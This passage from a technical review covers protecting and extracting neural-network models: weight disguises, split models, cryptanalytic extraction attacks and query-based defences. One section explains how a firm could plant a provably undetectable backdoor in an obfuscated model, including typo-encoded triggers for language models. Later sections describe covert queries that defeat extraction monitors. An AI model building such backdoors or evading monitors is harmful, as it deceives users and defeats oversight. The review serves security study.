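Other tools disguise the model file instead. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes CustomDLCoder, which turns a model into ordinary program code, and DynaMO, which couples obfuscated operators together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, classifies both as software-level concealment. With these tools, the whole calculation still runs on a device the attacker may control.

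### Hiding an architecture among decoys

Proteus, built by Gao and colleagues, addresses a different attacker: the outside specialist a firm may want to use to make its network run faster. The specialist normally has to see the computational graph, which shows every operator and how they are connected. The firm may not want to reveal that graph, and the specialist may not want to hand over its optimisation software. Proteus lets the specialist optimise the network without knowing which network it is.

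The firm first cuts the graph into n pieces of similar size. Proteus does this by merging randomly chosen neighbouring nodes until n groups are left, repeating the process several times and keeping the most even result. It then hides each piece among k decoys, which it makes in two stages:

- A generative model trained on graphs proposes layouts, and Proteus selects those whose statistics, such as size and average number of connections, are spread evenly around those of the real piece.
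- A constraint solver fills each layout with operators that fit together. Proteus keeps the combinations that most resemble real networks, in which a convolution, for example, is often followed by an activation such as ReLU.

The specialist optimises all n(k + 1) pieces and sends them back. The firm picks out the real ones and joins them. Anyone else would have to choose correctly from every group, which gives (k + 1)ⁿ possible networks. With 10 pieces and 19 decoys for each, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible networks, although the specialist optimises only 200 pieces.

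Cutting the graph prevents optimisations that span two pieces. With one optimiser, the networks were on average 8% slower than the best attainable, and at most 12% slower. With another, they were 2% slower on average. The specialist's work grows with the number of decoys. This is acceptable when software does the optimising, but Gao and colleagues concede that it is not when people do it by hand.

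To test the decoys, Gao and colleagues trained a neural network to tell real pieces from artificial ones, using every model except the one they wanted to protect. They report that an attacker using this network still faced between 10⁷ and 10³² possible architectures. These numbers depend on how well the attacker can judge a single piece. If a better classifier narrowed each group of 20 to two, the ten trillion possibilities would shrink to 1,024.

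An attacker may not need the whole network. If the firm's innovation is one unusual block, the attacker only has to find it among 20 pieces, rather than find the right network among ten trillion. An unusual block may also be the easiest to find, because Proteus models its decoys on known architectures. Gao and colleagues add decoys made by slightly altering popular networks, but these help most when the protected network resembles a popular one.

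### Disguising weights outside a secure enclave

Many processors have a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area that even the device's owner cannot read. A firm could run its entire model there, but an enclave in an ordinary processor is slower than a graphics processor (GPU), and most GPUs with their own enclaves are recent server models. Many schemes therefore give the GPU a disguised copy of the weights. The GPU does the large multiplications, and the enclave corrects the results.

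The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or using the GPU would be pointless. The simplest disguises therefore multiply each column of a weight matrix by a secret number and shuffle the columns. Suppose two columns of a public model are (4, 1) and (1, 3), and the firm's training changed them to (4.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 3.1). The enclave doubles the first trained column, halves the second and swaps them, so the GPU receives (0.45, 1.55) and (8.2, 2.0). But (8.2, 2.0) still points in almost the same direction as (4, 1), so an attacker with the public model can undo the swap.

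Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, recount how Wang and others used this weakness in *Game of Arrows* (2025). Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares directions to recover the order of the columns, then uses the model's answers to estimate their lengths. It works against five widely used disguises. Wang and others proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which turns each column w into

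w′ = p·w + q·v

before shuffling. The mask v is a secret vector, the same for all columns of a layer, while p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column. For an input x, the GPU returns p(x·w) + q(x·v). The enclave needs to compute x·v only once for the whole layer. It can then subtract q times this value from each result and divide by p.

ArrowCloak made the disguised directions almost as dissimilar as random vectors, and ArrowMatch then did little better than an attacker who had only the model's answers. But all the masks in a layer lie along the same line. Liu and colleagues use this in an attack called ArrowRevelio:

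1. They use singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to estimate the direction of v.
2. They remove this direction from the disguised columns. A column with hundreds of numbers loses only one dimension and keeps most of its resemblance to the public model.
3. They find the one-to-one matching between disguised and public columns that gives the best overall fit.
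4. They estimate the remaining coefficients and reconstruct the private weights.

The attack needs the public model and the disguised weights, but no outputs from the private model. Across six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. A reconstructed image-segmentation model agreed with the original on 98% of its output.

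ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving the noisy linear equations of LWE. Liu and colleagues found three mistakes in this argument. First, the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE, when a proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Second, the rewritten equation is wrong, because converting the numbers to integers multiplies one side by a scale factor twice and the other side once. Third, LWE requires independent random matrices and errors, but in ArrowCloak both come from the same private weights.

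One possible repair is to use many mask directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on a sentiment task with BERT-base, a small language model. The reconstructed model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs with 64 directions, but on only 48% with 512, which is no better than guessing between two answers. With 512 directions, they still matched 99.98% of the columns.

But this repair removes the reason for using the GPU. The columns in BERT-base have 768 numbers, so a square layer needs about 590,000 multiplications per input vector. With 512 directions, the correction alone requires about 786,000 multiplications in the enclave.

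*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) presents another attack, COLLAPSE, whose targets include ArrowCloak, and proposes a stronger disguise. According to the review of on-device protection, another scheme, GroupCover, gives an attacker no useful information because its random disguise leaves the attacker no better option than guessing. ArrowCloak's near-random directions seemed similarly reassuring, so a claim like this needs a proof or a serious attempt to break the scheme.

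ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio both depend on a public starting model. A firm that trained its network from scratch would not give the attacker this help, but it would lose the savings from fine-tuning.

### Keeping part of the model back

A firm can also withhold some of the weights altogether. NNSplitter, which *SoK* describes, leaves an obfuscated model on the device and keeps a small set of secrets in trusted hardware. SLIP, the subject of Jain and colleagues' paper, splits every weight matrix into a sum:

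W = W_C + W_D

The firm uses singular value decomposition to split W into W_C, which holds the most important components, and W_D. A trusted party, such as the firm's server, keeps W_C, and the device gets W_D. For each layer, the device does most of the multiplication and the server adds its part.

The server adds a random mask to the layer's input before sending it to the device. Without the mask, in the worst case the device could work out the layer's output from the next layer's input, and after enough queries it could solve a system of linear equations for W.

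The first unit in the opening example has the weights (2, −1). The server splits them, keeping (1, −2) and giving the device (1, 1). If the layer's input is (3, 1), the server adds the mask (4, 6) and sends (7, 7). The device returns 7 + 7 = 14. The server subtracts the mask's contribution, 4 + 6 = 10, which leaves 4. The weights it kept give 3 − 2 = 1, so the total is 5, the same as 2·3 − 1. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the masked numbers look completely random.

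Jain and colleagues prove that a semi-honest device learns nothing from the messages beyond the input, the output and its own part of the model. They also give a version that detects wrong results from a malicious device, except with negligible probability. However, the server has to take part in every layer and prepare each mask's contribution in advance. Without a shortcut, this preparation takes as much work as the multiplication the server hands over.

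The proof also assumes that the split is safe, meaning that W_D does not help an attacker build a better copy than the model's answers alone would allow. Singular value decomposition is a heuristic for finding such a split. If the model started from public weights, an attacker could try filling in the missing part from the public version, as ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio did with disguised columns. The proof does not show how well this attack would work on a particular network.

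*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) encrypts only part of the network instead. The function owner looks for a small set of neurons without which accuracy drops sharply, and encrypts them homomorphically. The input owner runs the whole network on its own machine, so its data stay there. It multiplies the encrypted neurons' output by a random value and sends the result to the function owner, who decrypts it and sends it back. The input owner then removes the random value and runs the rest of the network unencrypted. This takes up to 97% less time and memory than encrypting the whole network.

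Ren and colleagues assume a semi-honest input owner who knows the architecture and the unencrypted weights but does not have the training data. However, a drop in accuracy without the core neurons is weak evidence of secrecy, because a thief would train replacements for them using other data or the model's own outputs.

The decrypted values may reveal even more, because the input owner can know both the inputs and the outputs of the encrypted neurons. If the encrypted part is linear, the owner can use the linear-equation attack that SLIP's masks prevent. An ordinary filter that looks at 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 28 parameters, including its constant, so 28 suitable patches of a single image could be enough to find them.

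### Backdoors that no user can find

Like the function owner, a hospital that installs an obfuscated classifier needs protection, because it has to trust a program it cannot inspect. Kalavasis and colleagues show that even full access to the program's text would not help the hospital. In their example, a bank hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The bank can test the model's accuracy, but the consultancy may have added a backdoor that lets a tiny change to an application guarantee approval, and it could then sell such changes to applicants.

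A simple backdoor would check whether the last digits of the input contain a password. Anyone who read the program would find the check and the password. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a firm normally obfuscates its models before release by converting the trained network into a circuit, applying iO and converting the result back into a network. A dishonest firm inserts a backdoor before the obfuscation.

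It divides each input into its significant bits, m, and its least significant bits, which hold two strings, s and t. It also chooses a secret seed s* and a pair of keys for digital signatures. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a seed to twice its length. The altered circuit then works as follows:

- If G(s) = G(s*) and t is a valid signature of m, it returns the result the firm wants.
- Otherwise it returns the honest model's answer for m.

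The circuit contains G(s*) and the public key for checking signatures, but the firm keeps s* and the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the firm writes s* and a signature into the least significant bits of the input. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 such bits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Changing them alters each pixel's brightness by at most one step out of 255.

To see why nobody can find the backdoor, suppose the firm replaces G(s*) with a truly random 256-bit string. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings but only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed produces this one is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The condition therefore almost certainly never holds, and the circuit gives the honest model's answer for every input. If the firm pads the honest circuit to the same size, iO makes the obfuscated versions of these two circuits indistinguishable. No efficient test can tell the generator's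 output from a random string, so nobody can tell the obfuscated circuit with the working backdoor from either of them.

The signature prevents others from using the backdoor. Someone who sees a manipulated loan application learns s*, but cannot sign a different application without the firm's key.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and that efficient, secure iO exists for polynomial-size circuits. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they are enough to build both the generator and the signatures. The theorem also requires that the network's output change by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in its input. Under these conditions, the firm can plant the backdoor in polynomial time, and an arbitrarily small change to the input can then bring the output arbitrarily close to the one the firm wants.

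For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues propose hiding the trigger in a prompt's wording, for instance by treating each deliberate typo as a 1 and each correct spelling as a 0. They assume a suitable way of hiding messages exists and leave open how to stop others from reusing the trigger.

The result is theoretical for now, because nobody can run iO on a network of useful size. Kalavasis and colleagues leave building such backdoors with practical obfuscators to future work. The theorem also compares only obfuscated models with each other, so it does not show that a firm could hide this backdoor in a network it releases without obfuscation. Still, it exposes a conflict in the case for obfuscation, because the same property that protects the weights from theft also keeps users from finding the backdoor.

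A user can still try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Rounding every input before running the network would erase a trigger in the lowest bits, and correcting the spelling of a prompt would erase one made of typing errors. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that an attacker could modify the backdoor to withstand such defences. The attacker could, for example, move the trigger into more significant bits, although this would make the changes to the input easier to notice.

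Alternatively, an auditor trusted by both sides could inspect the plain network and then obfuscate it, so that the dishonest firm could not alter the circuit in between. But the firm could have planted a backdoor during training, and the auditor would have to find it in the plain weights. In 2022 Goldwasser and others showed that for one restricted kind of model, based on random Fourier features, even someone with all the weights cannot detect a backdoor if a continuous version of LWE is hard.

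## Extracting a model through its answers

Garbled circuits, obfuscated programs and disguised weights all have to give the right answers to be useful. The hospital enters a patient's values x and gets f(x), and it can also enter invented values. In model extraction, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next input. The attack needs only these pairs of inputs and answers, so it works the same way whether the firm publishes its circuit, garbles it or never lets it leave the server.

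The definition of private function evaluation (PFE) permits extraction through answers, since its simulator receives the output. After a thousand runs of a perfect protocol, the hospital holds a thousand pairs (x, f(x)) and the side information Φ(f). A customer of an ordinary web service would hold the same thousand pairs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore treat the two cases as one problem, in which an attacker can only query the model, without timing or other side channels. They count obfuscated models, prediction services and secure inference as examples. In their view, work on secure inference often implicitly assumes that predictions reveal little about the model.

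### A linear model in three queries

Suppose the firm's classifier is a linear model:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ − 2

The hospital knows that the model is linear but knows none of its three numbers. It makes three queries:

- (0, 0) gives −2, which is the constant.
- (1, 0) gives 0. The score rose by 2, so the first weight is 2.
- (0, 1) gives −3. The score fell by 1, so the second weight is −1.

A linear model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to extract it. With two inputs, the three query points must not lie on one line, because the scores along a line don't determine the scores on either side of it. If the firm returns a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) instead of the score, the hospital can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)).

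A universal circuit would also hide that the model is linear, but the hospital can guess this and test it with a fourth query. The recovered formula predicts −1 for (1, 1), so any other answer would show that the guess is wrong.

### The learnable-function lemma

Some functions can have a perfect obfuscation that conceals nothing an extractor wants. Suppose that for some family of functions there is an efficient learner L, which queries any function in the family and then writes down a program that computes it exactly. This gives an obfuscator for the family. To obfuscate a circuit C, the firm lets the learner query C and publishes the program that the learner writes:

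O(C) = L^C

This obfuscator meets all three conditions for a virtual black box:

- O(C) computes the same function as C, because L learns exactly.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C, because L runs in polynomial time and cannot write more than it has time for.
- The simulator may query C, so it can run L itself. It obtains a program with the same probability distribution as O(C) and gives it to the attacker A. The probabilities Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] and Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1] are therefore equal, and their difference is exactly 0, where the definition only asks for a negligible one.

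For the linear model, the learner makes the three queries above and writes down "2, −1, −2". That list is a perfect virtual black box. It hides how the firm wrote its program, including any dummy gates in the circuit, but it shows every weight in plain text.

A proof that an obfuscator is perfect is therefore no evidence that the model resists extraction. The firm would also need a reason to believe that nobody can efficiently learn its function from queries. The lemma applies only when the function can be learned exactly, but an approximate copy is enough for many attackers.

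### What counts as a copy

Even an ideal attacker cannot determine the firm's exact weights from the model's answers, because swapping units or moving a positive factor across a ReLU leaves every answer unchanged. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add that the same is true of merging two units with identical weights or dropping a unit that the next layer ignores. However, a network that always gives the same answers as the original would be just as useful as an exact copy.

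Such a network is functionally equivalent to the original. Because computers round numbers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov use a definition with some tolerance. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for a random x from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

So ε limits the error on an ordinary input, and δ limits the share of inputs on which the copy may be further off.

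Approximate copies come in two kinds, depending on the attacker's purpose. A competitor wants a copy that does the task well, so if the firm's classifier wrongly refers some healthy patients, the competitor would prefer a copy that doesn't. An attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, meaning a copy that makes the same mistakes.

### Reading weights from kinks

ReLU networks are much easier to copy than their size suggests, because they consist of linear pieces and the places where the pieces meet reveal the weights. The two-unit network from the opening example shows how:

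h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + 1)
score = h₁ + 4h₂ − 2

The hospital sets x₂ = 2 and varies x₁. The score then follows three straight lines:

| Range of x₁ | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 10 − 4x₁ | −4 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 − 2x₁ | −2 |
| Above 3 | 2x₁ − 4 | 2 |

There are kinks at x₁ = 1, where h₁ switches on, and at x₁ = 3, where h₂ switches off. Researchers call such inputs critical points, and an attacker can find them by binary search.

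At the critical point (1, 2), the hospital measures how sharply the score bends in different directions. It takes a small step ε in a direction Δ, then the same step backwards, and computes

[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

This is 0 wherever the network is straight. At the kink it equals the weight of h₁ in the score times the size of the change in 2x₁ − x₂ per unit step. With ε = 0.1, the hospital gets:

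- along x₁: (5.8 + 6.4 − 12) / 0.1 = 2
- along x₂: (6.4 + 5.7 − 12) / 0.1 = 1
- along both at once: (6.1 + 6.0 − 12) / 0.1 = 1

The first weight is therefore twice as large as the second in magnitude. Their signs differ, because the third result would be 3 if they were the same. The unit's weights are thus (2, −1) or a multiple of that, and its constant must be 0 because its input is zero at (1, 2). The same measurements at (3, 2) show that the other unit has weights (−1, 1) and constant 1, up to a common factor.

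The hospital doesn't yet know on which side of a kink the unit is active, since ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) bend at the same place by the same amount. In this small network, it can find out by looking for a region where the score stays constant. Around (−3, −5) the score is always −2, so both units must be off there, which determines both signs. The hospital can then find the weights in the last line with a few more queries.

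In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its output for any input, and then treats the second layer as the first. This gets harder with depth because the attacker can't freely choose the inputs to later layers. For example, a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, so the attacker can't make it pass one to the next layer.

### From linear models to deep networks

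In 2016 Tramèr and others copied logistic regression models and decision trees from services that returned precise confidence values. For neural networks, they settled for copies that did the task well. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) say this work revived an old problem. Charles Fefferman had proved in 1994 that the answers of a network with smooth sigmoid units determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes.

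In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used the kinks in a practical attack. They recovered a digit classifier with 128 hidden units and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. On every possible image, the copy's score differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, sees the raw score, can submit any real numbers as inputs and gets answers computed with 64-bit precision.

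Their weak point was finding the signs, which in general required trying every combination, or 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a layer of 256 units. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three faster methods, the most widely applicable of which they call neuron wiggling. At a critical point of the target unit, the attacker looks for a tiny change in the input that affects this unit strongly and its neighbours weakly. The change passes through to the output if the unit is on, but ReLU blocks it if the unit is off. Comparing the effects of the change in opposite directions gives a vote for one sign, and about 200 votes were normally enough. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the methods on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units, using systems of equations for the first and last of these layers and neuron wiggling for the other six. Starting from weights that were already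 correct except for their signs, the methods found all the signs in about half an hour on a 256-core computer.

Earlier attacks could not recover those weights beyond the third layer, and Liu and colleagues found two reasons why. At any one critical point, some units of the previous layer are off, so the equations leave part of the target unit's weights undetermined. Kinks from deeper layers can also look like kinks of the layer under attack. After correcting for both problems, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish, although each layer had only eight units.

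The attacks recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but this overstates the copies' accuracy, because on about a quarter of the inputs the output depended on at least one of the few missing weights. The full attack failed at the seventh layer of a network with 16 units per layer.

### Finding the architecture as well

These attackers know how many layers and units the network has. Their measurements at critical points produce many candidate units, and they need these counts to know how many to keep. Hiding the architecture as well as the weights, as PFE does, might therefore seem a good defence.

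Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed this requirement. Their attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and runs part of the extraction for each guess. If the layer has 10 units and the attacker guesses 12, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, because two of the guessed units do not exist. The number of zeros always equals the number of extra units guessed. A second test works for networks whose layers do not get wider. The attacker looks for pairs of inputs that should give equal outputs, and finds them only once the guess is right.

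Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested. The largest had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters. Recovering it took 8 to 14 million queries and between 44 minutes and two and a half hours. In some runs on smaller networks, they gave the attack the correct signs so that errors in sign recovery would not affect the result. The attacker must know that the network is a fully connected ReLU network and must see its raw output. Under these conditions, the attacker can learn the architecture from the network's answers, even though a universal circuit is designed to hide it.

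### When the answer is only a label

A firm can return only "yes" or "no". The hospital then cannot see the kink at (1, 2), because the answer is yes on every side of it. But it can still find the boundary between yes and no, where the score is zero. In the example, this boundary has three straight pieces, which meet at (1, 0), where unit h₂ switches, and at (−0.5, −1), where unit h₁ switches.

With hundreds of inputs, the flat pieces of the boundary meet along edges instead of at points. Each edge lies in the flat surface where some unit's input is zero. Two different edges from the same first-layer unit determine this surface, which gives the unit's weights up to a scale factor.

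In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used such edges for the first label-only attack whose queries and running time both grow polynomially. They recovered the 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with four hidden layers, but only as a proof of concept. They assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and they calculated some quantities from the network's own weights. They also did not count the time needed to sort the edges by unit, which would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) presents a sorting method several orders of magnitude faster and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

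Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) published the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their method finds the signs from edges the attacker has already collected, so this step needs no more queries. They extracted classifiers with four and six hidden layers of 16 units. The smaller ones took about 5 billion queries each and the larger ones about 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, those queries would take two months and more than three years, respectively.

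The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the figure does not measure how often the copies would agree on real images. The attack also may not stay polynomial for every network. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo showed that as a network gets deeper, it becomes exponentially harder to observe a switch in units that are almost always on. They proposed recovering such units through the kinks of the following layer.

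| Attack | Attacker sees | Largest network | Queries | Attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Scores | 1 layer of 128 units | 3 million | Architecture |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Scores | 8 layers of 256 | Signs only | Architecture, and all weights except their signs |
| Liu and colleagues | Scores | 8 layers of 8 | 0.3 to 0.9 billion | Architecture |
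| Shen and colleagues | Scores | 2 layers of 64 | 8 to 14 million | Type of network |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 3 layers of 256 and one of 64 | Proof of concept | Architecture, earlier layers and some internal values |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 layers of 16 | 106 billion | Architecture |

All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the number of queries needed grows quickly with depth. For the foreseeable future, exact extraction threatens small classifiers like the firm's much more than large models.

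### Language models: the last layer and distillation

A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into one score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which is much longer than the list. If there were only two internal numbers and five words, the five scores would always be a combination of the same two columns of weights, so every set of scores would lie in one plane. Anyone who collected many sets of scores could find that plane. Its dimension is the number of internal numbers, and the plane itself gives the last layer's weights, apart from a change of coordinates.

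*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of attack to commercial models. For less than $20, the attack recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage and revealed their hidden dimensions, 1,024 and 2,048. It also revealed the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the paper estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. The attack does not reach earlier layers, so it yields only a little of the architecture and a small part of the weights.

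Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies much more of what a model can do. The attacker sends many prompts, records the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the original's architecture and doesn't learn any of its weights. Developers regularly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

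Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying capabilities of its model Claude in this way. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. The figures do not measure how much the laboratories' models improved as a result.

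Anthropic's customers never receive Claude's program, encrypted or not, so the attackers learned no more about it than they would have from a perfect PFE protocol. The number of exchanges is close to the number of queries Shen and colleagues needed for 55,000 parameters. At that rate, attackers could not copy a large model exactly, but each reply may contain hundreds of words of usable training material.

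### Functions that are hard to learn from answers

Not every function gives itself away. A single ReLU unit can already hide a password. Suppose its 64 inputs may each be only +1 or −1, and its weights s₁ to s₆₄ are a secret string of the same kind:

f(x) = ReLU(s₁x₁ + … + s₆₄x₆₄ − 63)

The sum is 64 if the input matches the secret string and at most 62 otherwise, so the function returns 1 for the secret string and 0 for everything else. An attacker would need about 2⁶³ queries on average to find the string, but only if the firm enforces the limits on the inputs. An attacker who can enter any number could send 1,000 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The function would then return 937 if s₁ is +1 and 0 if it is −1. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole string in 64 queries.

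The password function is also easy to copy approximately, since a program that always returns 0 is wrong on only one input. Pseudorandom functions are hard to copy even approximately, because no efficient learner without the key can predict the output on a new input better than by guessing, however it chooses its queries. A ReLU network can compute such a function on bits, because 1 − ReLU(a + b − 1) computes NAND. If pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient method can extract every neural network.

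Two other hardness results have less bearing on extraction than they may seem to. In 1993 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-neuron network can fit a given list of examples. As Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out, an extractor is in a better position because it chooses its own inputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov mention a second result, that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. This result applies to learners that see only statistics of the answers, whereas an extractor sees each answer.

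None of this protects the firm's classifier. A hardness theorem for a class of networks shows that some networks in that class are hard to learn, and the known hard ones were built to behave like ciphers. Training has the opposite aim, because a useful classifier treats similar patients similarly. This regularity lets a copy fill in answers it has not seen. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen queries, and say they would be very surprised if networks designed only for accuracy did so by accident.

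### Watching and limiting the queries

Firms can still make extraction harder by acting on the queries or the answers. For example, they can look for suspicious clients. The attacks on kinks stand out because they use many nearly identical inputs with values that no real image or patient would have. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most existing defences assume that an extractor's queries differ from normal ones in this way. That assumption fails when a competitor trains a copy on ordinary medical records.

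In 2022, Ari Karchmer proved a more basic limit on monitors that examine a client's queries and decide whether to cut the client off. A monitor should leave honest clients alone and stop extractors before they have a good copy of the model. No efficient monitor can do both for decision trees of polynomial size if learning parity with noise (LPN), one of the assumptions behind indistinguishability obfuscation, is hard enough. The proof uses covert learning, a technique Karchmer had developed with Ran Canetti. The attacker disguises its chosen queries so that nobody can efficiently tell them from an honest client's, but can still learn the model from the answers.

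The theorem rules out a monitor that always recognises an extractor. It covers decision trees but not neural networks, and the firm can still limit the number of queries or change its answers.

Secure computation makes monitoring even harder because it hides the hospital's inputs, so the firm cannot notice that the hospital is entering invented patients whose values change in tiny steps. The firm could add a check to the circuit, such as one that rejects impossible values, which would stop the attack on the password function. But to detect a pattern across many queries, the circuit would have to store earlier inputs in encrypted form.

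The firm can still cap the number of runs unless it has handed over an obfuscated program. A cap of 10,000 predictions would stop every neural-network attack in the table above, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from extracting a linear model with a few hundred inputs. Caps per customer also fail if one attacker can pose as many customers. According to Anthropic's figures, the accused laboratories averaged only about 670 exchanges per account.

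A firm can also make users do more computation for each query. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a service that makes users solve a computational puzzle before they can read a prediction. The puzzles get harder for an account whose queries seem to extract an unusual amount of information. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but the firm must again see the queries to estimate how much information they extract.

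Secure computation has a similar effect by accident. With the earlier estimate of 1,824 garbled tables for each weight, one prediction from the network with 100,480 parameters requires almost 6 gigabytes of data. The 3 million queries of the 2020 attack would require about 17 petabytes. This is a real obstacle, but it comes from the protocol's inefficiency, not from hiding anything. Honest clients also need the same amount of data for each prediction, and making the protocol more efficient would make extraction easier too.

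### Giving coarser answers

Returning less detail is the simplest measure, and it works even when the firm cannot see the inputs. But returning only the highest few scores achieves little. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports an attack on networks with a variant of ReLU. The attack remains polynomial when only the highest few scores are returned, and the number of scores hardly affects how much work it takes.

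Rounding the scores hinders the attack more. In the two-unit example, the kink changed the sum of the scores by only 0.1 or 0.2, which would vanish if the firm rounded to whole numbers. The hospital could take larger steps, but along x₁ the next kink is only 2 away, and a step beyond it would combine the effects of both units. In a large network the kinks are much closer together. Circuits for secure computation usually work with rounded numbers already, whereas the published attacks on scores rely on 64-bit precision.

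Returning only the label helps most. Ito and colleagues needed billions of queries to extract networks of about 14,000 parameters from labels alone, while Shen and colleagues needed at most 14 million for a network about four times as large. But future attacks may narrow this gap. A label chosen from ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so learning 14,000 parameters to 20 bits each takes at least about 84,000 queries, far fewer than the present 5 billion.

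Coarser answers are also less useful to honest clients, as *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) points out. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether a patient only just exceeds the threshold. A competitor can also still train its own model on the labels. Some firms therefore prefer to detect stolen copies afterwards, for example by training the model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, which serve as a watermark. This may help in court, but an attacker can sometimes remove the watermark.

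### Changing the function

A firm can also alter the function itself. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a service that answers a limited number of sensitive queries accurately, then returns misleading probabilities. If the true probability is y and the attacker's unfinished copy would give p, the service returns 2p − y. Suppose y is 0.9 and p is 0.6. Returning the true probability would pull the copy up towards 0.9, but the false answer of 0.3 pushes it down by as much. However, the service has to estimate p, and an honest hospital that sends a sensitive query after the limit would get a wrong result.

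*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) describes a defense meant to make the kinks harder to interpret while barely changing the answers. It inserts parasitic layers, which are small convolutional networks that output nearly what they receive. Each one has four hidden layers and acts on a random selection of units, so it adds little computation. Its ReLU units create additional kinks that the attacker has to separate from the real ones.

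Parasitic layers that copy their input exactly may not hinder an attacker. For example, the function ReLU(z + 100) − 100 returns every z above −100 unchanged, and its only kink is at z = −100, which an attacker using ordinary values would never reach. A network trained to copy its input tends to find this sort of solution. Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the parasitic layers to add a little random-looking noise, which forces the kinks into the range of the real data. They also suggest that a server could insert different parasitic layers for each query. The function would then change slightly from query to query, and the small differences that the attacker measures would no longer be consistent with each other.

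Parasitic layers make the network deeper. This was an effective obstacle in 2020, when finding the signs took exponential time and no attack got past the third hidden layer. Later attacks have overcome both limits, at least for narrow networks. The attacker also doesn't have to separate the parasitic layers from the original ones, since a copy that includes both gives the same answers. A competitor who trains a model on the answers would hardly notice the change, because Chabanne and colleagues designed the layers to mostly preserve the predictions.

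## Extracting a model by breaking the rules of the protocol

A client who follows the protocol learns as much from a secure service as from an ordinary one that returns the same answers. But several fast protocols protect the model only if the client follows the rules. A client who breaks those rules can extract the weights with far fewer queries than an attack on an unencrypted service would need.

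### How values pass from layer to layer

These protocols are hybrids that use homomorphic encryption for some layers and garbled circuits for others. Homomorphic encryption handles addition and multiplication well but is poorly suited to ReLU, while garbled circuits handle ReLU well but are poorly suited to addition and multiplication. Between layers, the parties hold each intermediate value as two additive shares, random-looking numbers that sum to the value.

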